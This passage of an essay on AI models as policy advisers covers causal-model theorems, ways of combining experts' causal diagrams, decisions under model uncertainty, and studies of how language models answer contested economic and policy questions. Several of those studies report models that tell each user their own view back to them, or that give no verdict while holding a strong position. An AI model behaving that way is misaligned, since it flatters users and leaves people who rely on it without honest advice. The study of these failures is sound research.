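Suppose an agent makes a decision and a known scale scores the result. The agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls below that of the best possible way of deciding. Outside interventions change the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or flipping it, and the agent knows which intervention has happened. If its regret never exceeds a small amount δ under any intervention or random mixture of interventions, then in almost all such problems, someone who knew the scoring scale and saw only the agent's choices could work out which of the variables that affect the score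 influence each other, and by how much. The errors in this reconstruction are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, a city official might have to decide whether to reserve hotel rooms for families who may lose their homes. Reserving them gains 4 points if evictions rise and loses 1 point if they don't. An observer wants to find the probability *p* that evictions will rise if the government cuts the housing allowance.

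After a cut alone, reserving rooms gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, on average. If the government cuts the allowance but also bans evictions, reserving rooms is sure to lose 1. The observer tells the official that a cut alone has probability *q* and a cut plus a ban has probability 1 − *q*. The official should reserve rooms only if *q*(5*p* − 1) is greater than 1 − *q*. By varying *q*, the observer finds that the official switches at *q* = 1/3. At that point the two sides are equal, so 5*p* − 1 = 2 and *p* is 60%.

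The observer then repeats the exercise without the cut. If the official now switches at *q* = 2/3, the probability of more evictions is 30%. So the cut doubles the risk, and the observer has learned this without asking the official about allowances or evictions. An official who did not know the effect of the cut could hardly switch at the right point both times.

Real agents make mistakes. If the official may lose up to 0.1 points compared with the best choice, the switch after a cut could come anywhere between *q* = 0.30 and about 0.37, and the observer could infer only that *p* is between about 55% and 67%. Because of such errors, the theorem guarantees only an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

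The result counts against an adviser who knows only past patterns, because two accounts of why allowances and evictions moved together can fit the same records and still imply different switching points. But although the theorem shows that good decisions require causal knowledge, it doesn't follow that an adviser who picks a causal model and sticks to it will decide well. Richens and Everitt also prove that a nearly accurate model is enough for low regret, but they offer no such guarantee for a badly wrong one. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to choose its model in advance. An agent could start with five models, drop four as evidence came in, and satisfy the theorem just as well.

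The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular language model has a causal model of the economy. To apply it, someone would first have to show that the language model's advice holds up under interventions on all the variables that matter. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that do well only on average and sometimes act at random, but notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent tracks distinctions its tasks never test. A language model could do well on familiar policy questions and still have learned nothing about how people respond to an unfamiliar policy.

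In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reliably achieve goals with many steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. An agent that only needs to get the next step right can be optimal without learning this, much as Lucas's forecasters could do well without understanding policy. They also found that coping with a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If rents and wages rise together every year, a planner in a stable economy may not need to know which drives the other, but anyone predicting the effect of a rent cap needs to.

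Another gap between the 2024 proof and policy is that Richens and Everitt assume the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. Reserving hotel rooms fits this assumption because it leaves evictions unchanged, but a minister cuts an allowance to change something. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such decisions, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of them.

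### Claims that others can test

Stating a mechanism also lets other people test its parts. After the Finnish reform, researchers could drop the assumption that tenants bid with their allowances and keep what they knew about supply. If an adviser had reported only that most experts expected rents to rise somewhat, the reform would have shown that the forecast was too high, but not why.

Friedman's account had testable implications that a believer in the fixed curve would not have expected. Curves from periods with higher average inflation should lie higher, and reducing inflation should raise unemployment for a time, even in a country where prices are still rising by 45% a year.

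But people can protect a mechanism from the evidence. Friedman admitted that nobody could estimate the natural rate accurately and that it changes over time. If inflation rises while unemployment is at 5%, a defender of the theory can reply that the natural rate must have risen to 6%. Lucas dismissed the uniformly negative tests as "beside the point". He had a good reason, but an adviser with a bad theory could say the same thing just as confidently.

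A mechanism is testable only if the adviser commits to numbers before the results come in. In the example, inflation should reach 5% in year three with a natural rate of 5% and a full shift, 3.75% with a half shift, and 3% on a fixed curve. The test still takes three years and needs a government willing to run it, and most policies are never tested this way.

A language model can also write out a causal mechanism that played no part in producing its answer. This matters less to a client than to someone who wants to know how the language model works, because others can test the mechanism wherever it came from.

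### If everyone defers

Elga worried that if all advisers deferred to one another, no independent judgements would be left to count. Friedman's speech describes a consensus that such advisers might have preserved. He said that nearly all economists in the 1940s thought monetary policy could do little except keep interest rates low, and that hardly any still thought so two decades later. Friedman took part in that dispute, but he quoted enough leading economists of the 1940s to show how widespread the older view had been. Economists changed their minds because cheap-money policies failed in one country after another and because of new research into the Depression. An adviser who only reported the consensus would have followed this change without contributing to it.

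Some mistaken views can last a long time because nobody gains by correcting them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), using the Bank of Japan as an example. People who know that a share is overpriced can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price towards the right level, but they have no similar way to profit from correcting a central bank's overly tight policy. A market's consensus therefore deserves more trust than a committee's. However, bad incentives among experts don't make any particular critic correct, and most people who think they have spotted such a mistake may be wrong.

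*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, studies a related problem using mathematical models of research communities. In some of these models, scientists who share all their results agree sooner but settle on the worse theory more often, because a run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the better one.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a standard treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Three teams each try the new treatment on 10 patients. If they pool their results and give up when it has worked for fewer than 15 of the 30 patients, they have about a 10% chance of abandoning the better treatment. If each team uses only its own results and gives up after fewer than five successes, there is about a 0.5% chance that all three abandon it. Any team that continues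 can collect more evidence and later persuade the others.

This independence has a drawback. If the new treatment works only 40% of the time, teams that pool their results will keep using it about 18% of the time. Among independent teams, the chance that at least one keeps using it is about 75%, and that team's patients get worse care in the meantime. A research community may reasonably accept this, but a patient who asks which treatment to take wants the one most likely to work given all the evidence, and a minister who asks for advice is usually in the same position.

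The argument also favours many advisers with different causal models over a single adviser. If millions of people ask the same language model about policy, and its answers are all based on one account of how the economy works, they will hear less variety than before, even if that account is unorthodox.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to committing to a causal model is that an error in the model will affect all the advice based on it. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, but an adviser is sure that it is 5%. The adviser tells the government that it can hold unemployment at 5% and keep inflation at 2%. Inflation instead rises by half a point a year and reaches 7% after ten years. Advice on public-sector pay, interest rates and the budget will contain the same mistake, because it all uses the same inflation forecast.

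A consensus answer can be wrong on every question too, as the forecasting models of the 1960s were, but disagreement among the experts gives the client some warning. One model's answers will be consistent with each other whether or not the model is right. Suppose a government takes ten decisions on the advice of a model that has a 70% chance of being right, and that a wrong model gets all ten wrong. The chance of ten bad decisions is then 30%. If each piece of advice had the same 70% chance of being right but failed independently of the rest, the chance of ten bad decisions would be about 6 in a million. The expected number of good decisions is seven in both cases, but a government that could not survive ten failures should care a great deal about the difference in risk.

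Friedman advised central banks not to aim for the natural rate, because nobody could know it. He proposed that they instead increase the money supply at a steady, published rate of roughly 3 to 5% a year. This avoided relying on one uncertain number, but it assumed that people's demand for money is highly stable. Some of his later forecasts, which relied on the link between money and prices, failed. The history of the Phillips curve is therefore a good reason to ask how people will respond to a policy, but a much weaker reason to trust someone because they answered that question correctly before.

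## The case for keeping several causal models

An adviser in 1967 could have kept all three versions of the Phillips curve from the last section's table instead of choosing between the fixed curve and Friedman's. The adviser could then have told the government that holding unemployment at 3% would do little harm under the first two versions and serious harm under the third, and that inflation in the second year would start to show which was right.

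On this view, advisers should combine experts' accounts of how a policy works, not just their conclusions, partly because a panel's conclusions can contradict its own reasons.

### What a vote on conclusions loses

Suppose three economists agree that a more generous housing allowance will raise rents a lot if tenants use the extra money to bid for homes and the housing supply can't grow much, but not otherwise.

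| | Will tenants bid with the money? | Is supply rigid? | Will rents rise a lot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Economist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each economist is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A government that asks only whether rents will rise will be told "no" by two votes to one. If it asks about each part of the mechanism instead, the majority will answer "yes" both times, and the government will conclude that rents will rise.

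Nobody could tell from the two-to-one vote on rents how new evidence would change the economists' forecasts, either. If a survey of building sites shows that supply is rigid, economist 2 switches and the majority expects rents to rise. If the survey shows that supply is flexible, all three expect that rents won't rise.

Averaging probabilities can also make two causes look dependent when every expert believes they are independent. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine two experts who agree that famine comes from drought combined with political instability, and that neither affects the other. Suppose one expert gives each cause a 90% probability and the other gives each 10%. The averages are 50% for drought, 50% for instability and 41% for both together (the average of 81% and 1%). If the two were independent, as both experts believe, the probability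 of both would be 25%.

The averaged figures therefore imply that the probability of instability is 82% in a drought and 18% otherwise. This makes some sense for a forecaster, because a drought is evidence that the more pessimistic expert is right. But an aid agency that mistook the pattern for cause and effect would expect cloud seeding to reduce political instability, which neither expert believes.

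### Voting on the arrows

Bradley and colleagues propose combining experts' causal claims before their probabilities. Each expert draws a diagram with an arrow from every direct cause to its effect, and the panel then decides which arrows to keep.

A majority vote on each arrow can fail too. Suppose one expert thinks poor harvests cause famine, which causes political conflict. Another thinks famine causes conflict, which causes poor harvests. A third thinks conflict causes poor harvests, which cause famine. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, so the majority's diagram is a loop that nobody can work through from causes to effects.

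Bradley and colleagues prove that this is not just a defect of majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule for combining diagrams can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any set of diagrams, provided that no expert's own diagram contains a circle.
- **Acyclicity:** the combined diagram never contains a circle.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether the combined diagram has an arrow from one variable to another depends only on which experts drew that arrow, and the rule does not favour either including or omitting it.
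- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one expert whose diagram always becomes the combined diagram.

The first condition is probably the easiest to give up. If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and that causes come before their effects, no circle can arise. The panel could also prevent circles by requiring more than a majority for each arrow. With *m* variables, it is enough to require the support of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the experts. That means over three quarters for four variables and over 90% for ten, so a divided panel might keep hardly any arrows.

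Even if an arrow needs only a simple majority to be kept, the combined diagram can leave out an effect that every panel member accepts. Suppose everyone agrees that an allowance raises rents, but a third of the panel thinks it works through tenants' bids, a third through landlords' expectations and a third through young people leaving home sooner. No arrow gets a majority, so the combined diagram shows the allowance having no effect on rents.

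### Merging the models that fit

These difficulties arise because the panel has to end up with a single diagram. Alrajeh and colleagues drop that requirement. They merge the compatible models and keep the others separate.

Their test looks at each variable that two experts' models share. One model *dominates* the other for that variable if it has the same account of the variable's causes, perhaps in more detail. This involves three checks:

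1. The direct causes in the simpler model must be the nearest shared causes in the more detailed one, which may add steps in between.
2. In the more detailed model, outside influences must reach the variable only through those causes.
3. If we set all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, both must give the same value for this one.

Two models are compatible if, for every shared variable, one of them dominates. The merged model takes each variable's equation from the dominant model. It preserves each expert's conclusions and lets a policymaker work out the effect of combining actions that only one expert or the other had considered.

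Alrajeh and colleagues apply the test to a version of the famine example. One expert thinks conflict leads to famine only by reducing crop yields, while a second thinks it leads to famine directly. If we hold yields fixed and vary conflict, famine changes in the second model but not in the first, so the two are incompatible. A third expert agrees with the second and adds that government corruption causes the conflict. The second and third experts' models are compatible, and merging them gives the third expert's model.

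The policymaker then decides how likely each expert is to be right, here 40%, 60% and 50%, and treats these probabilities as independent.

| Who is right | Probability before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the second | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the third | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| The second and third | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

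The first expert cannot be right if either of the others is, so the calculation excludes those combinations. It also excludes the possibility that all three are wrong. The remaining figures add up to 0.56, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

The probability that an action works is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which it works. Fighting corruption helps only if the third expert is right, so it has a 54% chance of helping. If the agency has already secured the harvest, a ceasefire would still reduce famine in every model except the first, so it has an 86% chance of helping.

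The 54% looks too high because the experts' chances of being right aren't independent. The third expert's model contains everything in the second's, so the third can hardly be right if the second is wrong. Without that row, the figure would be 41%. Anyone using the method has to check for this kind of dependence.

Incompatible models may still agree about part of the system. Alrajeh and colleagues compare two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one from a Pennsylvania prison and one from Texas. In both, radicalisation comes partly from disorder and partly from a weak boundary between the prison and radical groups outside. The Pennsylvania account attributes disorder to corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners who roam freely, while the Texas account attributes it to rapid growth in prisoner numbers, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. Alrajeh and colleagues split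 each model into blocks and find that the blocks about the boundary are compatible. A prison service could therefore change rules that affect the boundary, such as those on street clothing or religious services, without first settling what causes disorder.

Experts can also disagree because they studied different things. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, record which possible causes each expert examined. In their example, one scientist finds that a reaction needs 9 units of its ingredients in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones. Another, who never considered temperature, finds that it needs 5. The first scientist can explain the second's result as the one that occurs in cool conditions, so the merged model uses the first scientist's rule. A vote on whether temperature matters would be a tie,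 although only one of the two had studied it. Similarly, an economist who had measured both supply and tenants' bids could explain the findings of one who had measured only supply.

### Acting when the models disagree

Some causal models can't be combined, and the government has to act anyway. Suppose it has two incompatible models of a housing reform, A and B, and four options. Option 1 works well if A is right, and option 2 works well if B is right. Option 3 is a compromise between them, and option 4 is a small pilot that the government can reverse.

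| Option | Payoff if A is right | Payoff if B is right | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | +10 | −8 | +1 | 18 |
| Option 2 | −8 | +10 | +1 | 18 |
| Compromise | −1 | −1 | −1 | 11 |
| Reversible pilot | +4 | +4 | +4 | 6 |

If the two models are equally likely, the pilot is the best option and the compromise is the worst. An adviser who averages the experts' recommendations could easily arrive at the compromise, as teams in the moon exercise did. But a policy halfway between two good ones can fail under both models. For example, a rent cap might be too loose to help many tenants but still tight enough to deter builders.

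If A has probability *p*, option 1 scores 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8, on average. This is more than the pilot's 4 when *p* is above two thirds. Similarly, option 2 is best when *p* is below one third. The pilot is best between those values, so the government doesn't need a precise probability. An adviser who puts A at 45% and one who puts it at 60% should both recommend the pilot.

Uncertainty about the model doesn't always affect the decision. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, finds that it matters most when neither model is close to certain, the models imply very different effects, and the harm from a mistake depends strongly on the size of the effect. In Kaptein's example, people who took job training are more likely to be in work. Training may have helped them, or people with good prospects may be more likely to sign up. Suppose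 the first explanation is 60% likely, and effective training is worth 10 points. If expanding the programme costs 3 points, it is worthwhile on average (0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3), so the doubt doesn't change the decision. If it costs 8 points, an adviser who adopts the more likely model expects a gain of 2 and recommends expansion, although the average result is a loss of 2.

The method has to average payoffs across the models. Kaptein also describes it as weighting each model's best policy by the model's probability, which, taken literally, would produce the compromise again.

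A policymaker who refuses to put any probability on A can still use *minimax regret*, a rule from statistical decision theory. Kaptein credits the economist Charles Manski with pioneering the use of that theory in policy evaluation. The policymaker calculates each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option under each model, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If B is right, option 1 scores −8 when option 2 would have scored +10, a regret of 18. The pilot's regret is never more than 6, so this rule also favors the pilot.

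Without the pilot, the two rules lead to different choices. Minimax regret favours the compromise, with a largest regret of 11 against 18, but either of the bolder options has a better average at even odds. The choice then depends partly on how bad a loss of 8 would be, which no causal model can determine.

The example may also make the pilot look better than a real one would be. A pilot would score 4 under both models if, for example, it revealed which was right and the delay lowered the score by 6 points, but a real one might reveal much less. People know that a pilot will end, and they often respond differently to temporary policies, as Lucas's calculation about tax credits showed. Few builders would put up flats because of a two-year allowance, so a pilot could make a permanent allowance look worse for rents than it would be. Some policies, such as a central bank's inflation target, can't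 be tried in one town.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

A single extreme estimate can dominate a weighted average. If supporters of model A raise their estimate of option 1's payoff from 10 to 1,000, option 1 beats the pilot once A's probability reaches 1.2%.

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky compares two ways of making decisions. *Sequence thinking* means making a best guess at each step of one model and accepting whatever follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the uncertain ones, no matter how high the stakes they imply. An adviser using cluster thinking might weigh a detailed causal model alongside the expert consensus and the record of similar plans.

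Karnofsky thinks that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. For example, the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, has ten steps, and he gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. If every step were 70% likely, the conclusion would be 2.8% likely. If one of those steps really had a 1-in-100,000 chance, the conclusion would be 70,000 times less likely.

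But Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, because it lets others see and challenge the assumptions. He also admits he resisted ideas that he later thought extremely important, such as the potential gains from letting workers move between countries, because he underestimated how much research lay behind them. Limiting the weight of uncertain models only works if the adviser can tell which models are uncertain. It also makes the advice harder to question, because a client can't easily argue with an adviser who finds no fault in a chain of reasoning but gives it little weight anyway.

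An adviser can avoid some of this by reporting two estimates, one based only on the arguments and evidence they have examined and one that also takes account of what other people think. The second is usually a better basis for a decision, but other advisers need the first.

Suppose three advisers take turns publishing the probability that a reform will raise rents. The first says 80%. The second privately thinks 40%, averages this with the first adviser's figure and publishes 60%. The third also thinks 40%, averages it with the two published figures and publishes 60% too. A minister who averages the three published figures gets 67%, although the advisers' own estimates average only 53%, because the first adviser's opinion has influenced all three figures. If each adviser published their own estimate alongside the averaged figure, the minister could average the original estimates. That would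 mostly remove Elga's worry that deference would leave no independent judgements to count.

A language model's two estimates are harder to separate, because the model learned the arguments and the experts' opinions from the same texts. Asking for both could still be useful, but the first estimate may be less independent than it looks.

### Panels of AI advisers

Developers could also try to preserve disagreement by building a panel of AI advisers. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had three language models argue for different answers to a city's housing crisis: rent control, looser zoning or public housing. Seven evaluators, each told to judge from a perspective such as security or pragmatism, then ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings.

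When the same model played every part, public housing won 23 of 25 debates. When different models played the evaluators, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and looser zoning 3, with 5 ties. Sela's measure of agreement runs from 14.3% for a 3–2–2 split to 100% for a unanimous vote. It fell from 46.0% to 22.9% on the housing question and from 70.9% to 46.1% on a question about child welfare, though the same child welfare option still won 32 of 35 debates.

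The extra disagreement was not necessarily an improvement, because some of it came from models that strayed from their assigned perspective. On housing, both sides argued faithfully in only 45% of the pairings where Sela expected a conflict of values. The models were also far smaller than today's leading systems, and Sela did not test whether one strong model could set out the same range of views by itself. The panel kept different values separate rather than different accounts of cause and effect, so it is only indirect evidence for keeping several causal models.

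Letting the evaluators discuss the question made matters worse. In an earlier version, where they saw each other's criticisms, they often switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that assigning personas and mixing models can change a discussion but does not reliably preserve the evidence each participant brings. It suggests remedies such as keeping a shared record of the evidence and explicitly tracking caveats.

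The pattern of a disagreement can be more informative than its size, as in the three economists' two-to-one vote. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes sorting cases by how AI agents' reasoning and decisions agree or differ, then using the result to choose between deciding, gathering more information and passing the case on. In a check on content moderation, the type of disagreement seemed to provide information that the amount did not.

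People also have to be able to use a panel's advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict things such as whether someone earned over $50,000 a year or would reoffend. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the three tasks, including the income task, where accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

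People found unanimous panels hard to resist. On the income task with three advisers, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when the wrong advice came from only two of them. In panels of five, a single dissenter also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the tasks. But after a 3–2 split, people became no more accurate, and on two tasks they became less confident.

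Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but weak advice may be part of the explanation. Even if the advisers' errors were independent, a 3–2 majority among advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. The participants also saw predictions with short explanations rather than rival models of a policy. Still, the study suggests showing people two or three models instead of five, and telling them when one disagrees with the others.

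### Who chooses the weights?

Someone still has to decide how likely each model is, and experts will often disagree about that too. In the four-option example, the decision may depend on whether A has a probability of 60% or 70%. Sela tried giving more weight to evaluators whose reasoning a stronger AI model judged truer to their assigned values. This changed the winner in 19 of 35 debates on housing. The highest-scoring evaluators mostly favoured looser zoning, but that may only reflect which small models had been given those roles.

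The choice of models matters as much as their weights. An adviser who lists two versions of A and one of B, and treats all three as equally likely, gives A a probability of two thirds, exactly the point at which option 1 ties with the pilot. Minimax regret doesn't use weights, but it is even more sensitive to which models are listed. Adding a far-fetched model in which the pilot loses 20 points and everything else scores 0 raises the pilot's largest regret to 20, and the compromise becomes the minimax-regret choice, however improbable the new model is.

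A long list of models also doesn't protect against an error they all share, like the one Lucas found in the forecasting models. In the famine calculation, the chance that all three experts were wrong was 12% before rescaling, and rescaling removed it.

Finally, an adviser can use a list of models to avoid giving an answer. "It depends on which model is right" is true of nearly every contested policy and can never be proved wrong. Adding probabilities helps only if the adviser revises them as the evidence changes. An adviser who always gives every model equal weight may end up calibrated but useless, like adviser A in the first section.

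To be useful, the adviser has to recommend something and say what would change the recommendation. For example, the adviser could recommend running the pilot because A has a 55% probability, and switching to option 1 if that probability rises above two thirds. The adviser could add that the probability should rise if rents in the pilot towns stay flat for a year. A minister can act on that advice, and the rents will later provide evidence for or against it.

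## What current AI models do when asked about policy, and why

Where experts agree on policy, a language model's answer is roughly a poll of them, as the case for consensus assumed. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic for yes-or-no answers on subjects such as vaccination, water fluoridation and free trade, and every model sided with the experts on all of them. But on contested questions, models respond in several ways, few of which amount to reporting a consensus.

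### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared AI models with the leading economists polled by the Clark Center. They collected 45,983 answers that 179 economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and January 2026, and put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They asked each model to respond as an expert academic economist, pick one of five answers, give its reasoning in a sentence or two, and state its confidence from 1 to 10.

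| Answer | Economists | All 15 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | not offered | not offered | not offered |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 5.78 | 7.47 | 6.49 | 8.41 |

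The models almost never chose "Strongly agree", yet they stated more confidence than the economists did. Gürdal and Torul think the lack of "Strongly agree" answers most plausibly comes from training that rewards neutrality. That explanation doesn't fit the other answers very well, because the models chose "Strongly disagree" nearly as often as the economists and "Uncertain" much less often. The models also differed widely from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "Uncertain" for a third of the propositions, and Grok 4.1 for fewer than one in a hundred.

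An adviser who always reported the panel's most common answer would match it every time. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched it most often, on 64.6% of the propositions, and Grok 4.1 least often, on 45.2%. Thirteen of the 15 models were still more conformist than the economists, who matched the most common answer 52.4% of the time even though their own votes helped decide it.

The models matched the panel worst when the economists disagreed. When the standard deviation of the economists' answers was one point higher on the five-point scale, the models' answers were 0.43 points further from the economists' most common answer. The models also did worse on propositions from after 2019, but controlling for the economists' disagreement removes about three quarters of that trend. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text and do badly without one.

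Disagreement within the panel explains part of this result. If a panel splits 40–35–25, only 40% of its members match the most common answer. A model that reasoned well might side with the 35%, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake about the economy. Many contested propositions also involve values. Every model matched the panel less often on "should" questions than on factual ones, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

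On the third of propositions that divided economists most, two economists gave the same answer 31.2% of the time, while two models did so 61.0% of the time. A consensus answer to a question that splits the profession would be "Uncertain", or a description of the split. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one of the DeepSeek models chose "Uncertain" more often as the economists' disagreement grew, but Grok 4.1 hardly ever chose it. Over all the propositions, models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company (69.2% versus 70.8% of the time), so an official who asked several companies' chatbots about a disputed tax would tend to hear more agreement than there is among economists.

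The models' confidence poorly predicted whether they would match the panel. If we read confidence as the probability of a match, only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had Brier scores below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Grok 4.1 scored 0.396; it averaged 84% confidence but matched the panel 45% of the time. The economists scored 0.321, worse than every model except Grok 4.1, but the scoring is unfair to them because it counts dissenters as wrong by definition, and the most confident economists were often dissenters.

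### Reading conviction from the reasons

Gürdal and Torul also tried to measure how much conviction the models' written reasons expressed, whatever label the model had picked. For each proposition, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications, one for each answer from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". They then converted the samples and the models' reasons into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Each reason received five similarity scores, one for each sample, and a formula turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

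share of an answer = exp(its similarity / 0.01) ÷ the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over all five answers

Suppose a model's reason has similarities of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.76 to the five samples, in order from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The formula gives 72% to "Strongly agree", 26% to "Agree" and about 2% to the other three combined.

The models picked "Strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, but this measure gave it an average share of 22.3% based on their reasons. Gürdal and Torul infer that the models reason with conviction and that training suppresses this conviction when they choose a label.

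The method is too fragile to support a claim that strong. Because the formula divides similarity scores by 0.01, a difference of 0.01 makes one answer 2.7 times as likely as another, so slight differences in how Claude phrased "agree" and "strongly agree" could matter a lot. Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes to the 0.01 don't alter their main findings. But the average shares for the five answers were 13.9%, 20.9%, 18.7%, 24.2% and 22.3%, not far from the 20% each that a method with no information would produce.

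The reasons also matched the panel on only 28% to 38% of propositions, compared with 45% to 65% for the labels. The measure's results do correlate with the economists' average answers, but much of the extra "conviction" may be noise. The two measures even give opposite ideological leanings. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that using Claude to write the samples may have favoured Anthropic's models. They also compared the models' reasons with the economists' votes, not with reasons the economists had written, so nobody knows how much conviction the method would find in a human expert.

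### Following the user, pressing a view or giving no verdict

People who ask a chatbot about policy rarely offer it a five-point scale, and they often reveal what they already think. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested how much that matters. They put 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, to six models in four ways:

- **Forced choice:** the model has to come down on one of two sides. Pradhan and colleagues call the result the model's own position, by which they mean what it does when made to choose, not a belief.
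- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical:** the user passes on a question someone has asked them, mentions leaning towards one side, and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the same, except that the user is the one who has to decide.

In the last three, the researchers ran every question several times for each side. Two AI judges scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores favouring the model's own position. *Own influence* is the average of the two sides' scores, and *ask influence* is half the difference between them.

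Grok 4.6, for example, argues against cancelling student debt. Its replies opened with "No" whether the user leaned for or against cancellation. The paper prints one reply to each kind of user, and both scored +4. Those two replies give an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. A model that scored +4 with one user and −4 with the other would have an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that gave both users an even list of considerations would score 0 on both measures.

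The results for the hypothetical version of the policy questions are below. Own influence plus ask influence is the average score when the user shares the model's position, and own influence minus ask influence is the average when the user doesn't.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Reply to a user who shares its position | Reply to a user who doesn't | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
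| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT tended to agree with the user, so two people with opposite views on a policy would typically each get support for their own view. Grok pressed its own position more than any other model, though not always. Its replies to users who disagreed with it averaged close to zero, yet it gave a verdict 97% of the time, so it must have opposed these users on some questions and agreed with them on others.

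Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse mostly gave no verdict, and their results in the table are almost identical. But when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. The lack of a verdict therefore often hid a strong position in Muse's case, but rarely in Sonnet's.

Lack of ability does not explain this behavior, because all six models argued for a given side at nearly full strength when asked, with an average ask influence of 3.87 out of 4 across all subjects. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines what a model does with its position when a user wants help.

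"Balanced" can therefore describe very different advisers. An auditor who measured only how far each model favours its own side would find five of the six close to neutral. But three of those five mostly agree with whoever is asking, one withholds a strong position, and one hardly takes a strong position. All six models are also balanced in the sense that they argue either side equally well on request. A model can do any of these things without telling the user what experts think or how likely a policy is to work.

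The models might rank differently with other wording, because the study used a single English template for each type of request and the user always stated a lean. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Most of the variation (88%) was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Language explained most of the rest, about five times as much as the choice of model.

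The role a prompt gives the model also affects its answer. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how 100 fictional Americans would vote on universal healthcare, and it predicted 65% support. When they had it estimate what would serve the same people best, mostly in the long term, support rose to 100%. A user can easily mistake an estimate of what would serve people best for a prediction of how they would vote.

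### What users are not told

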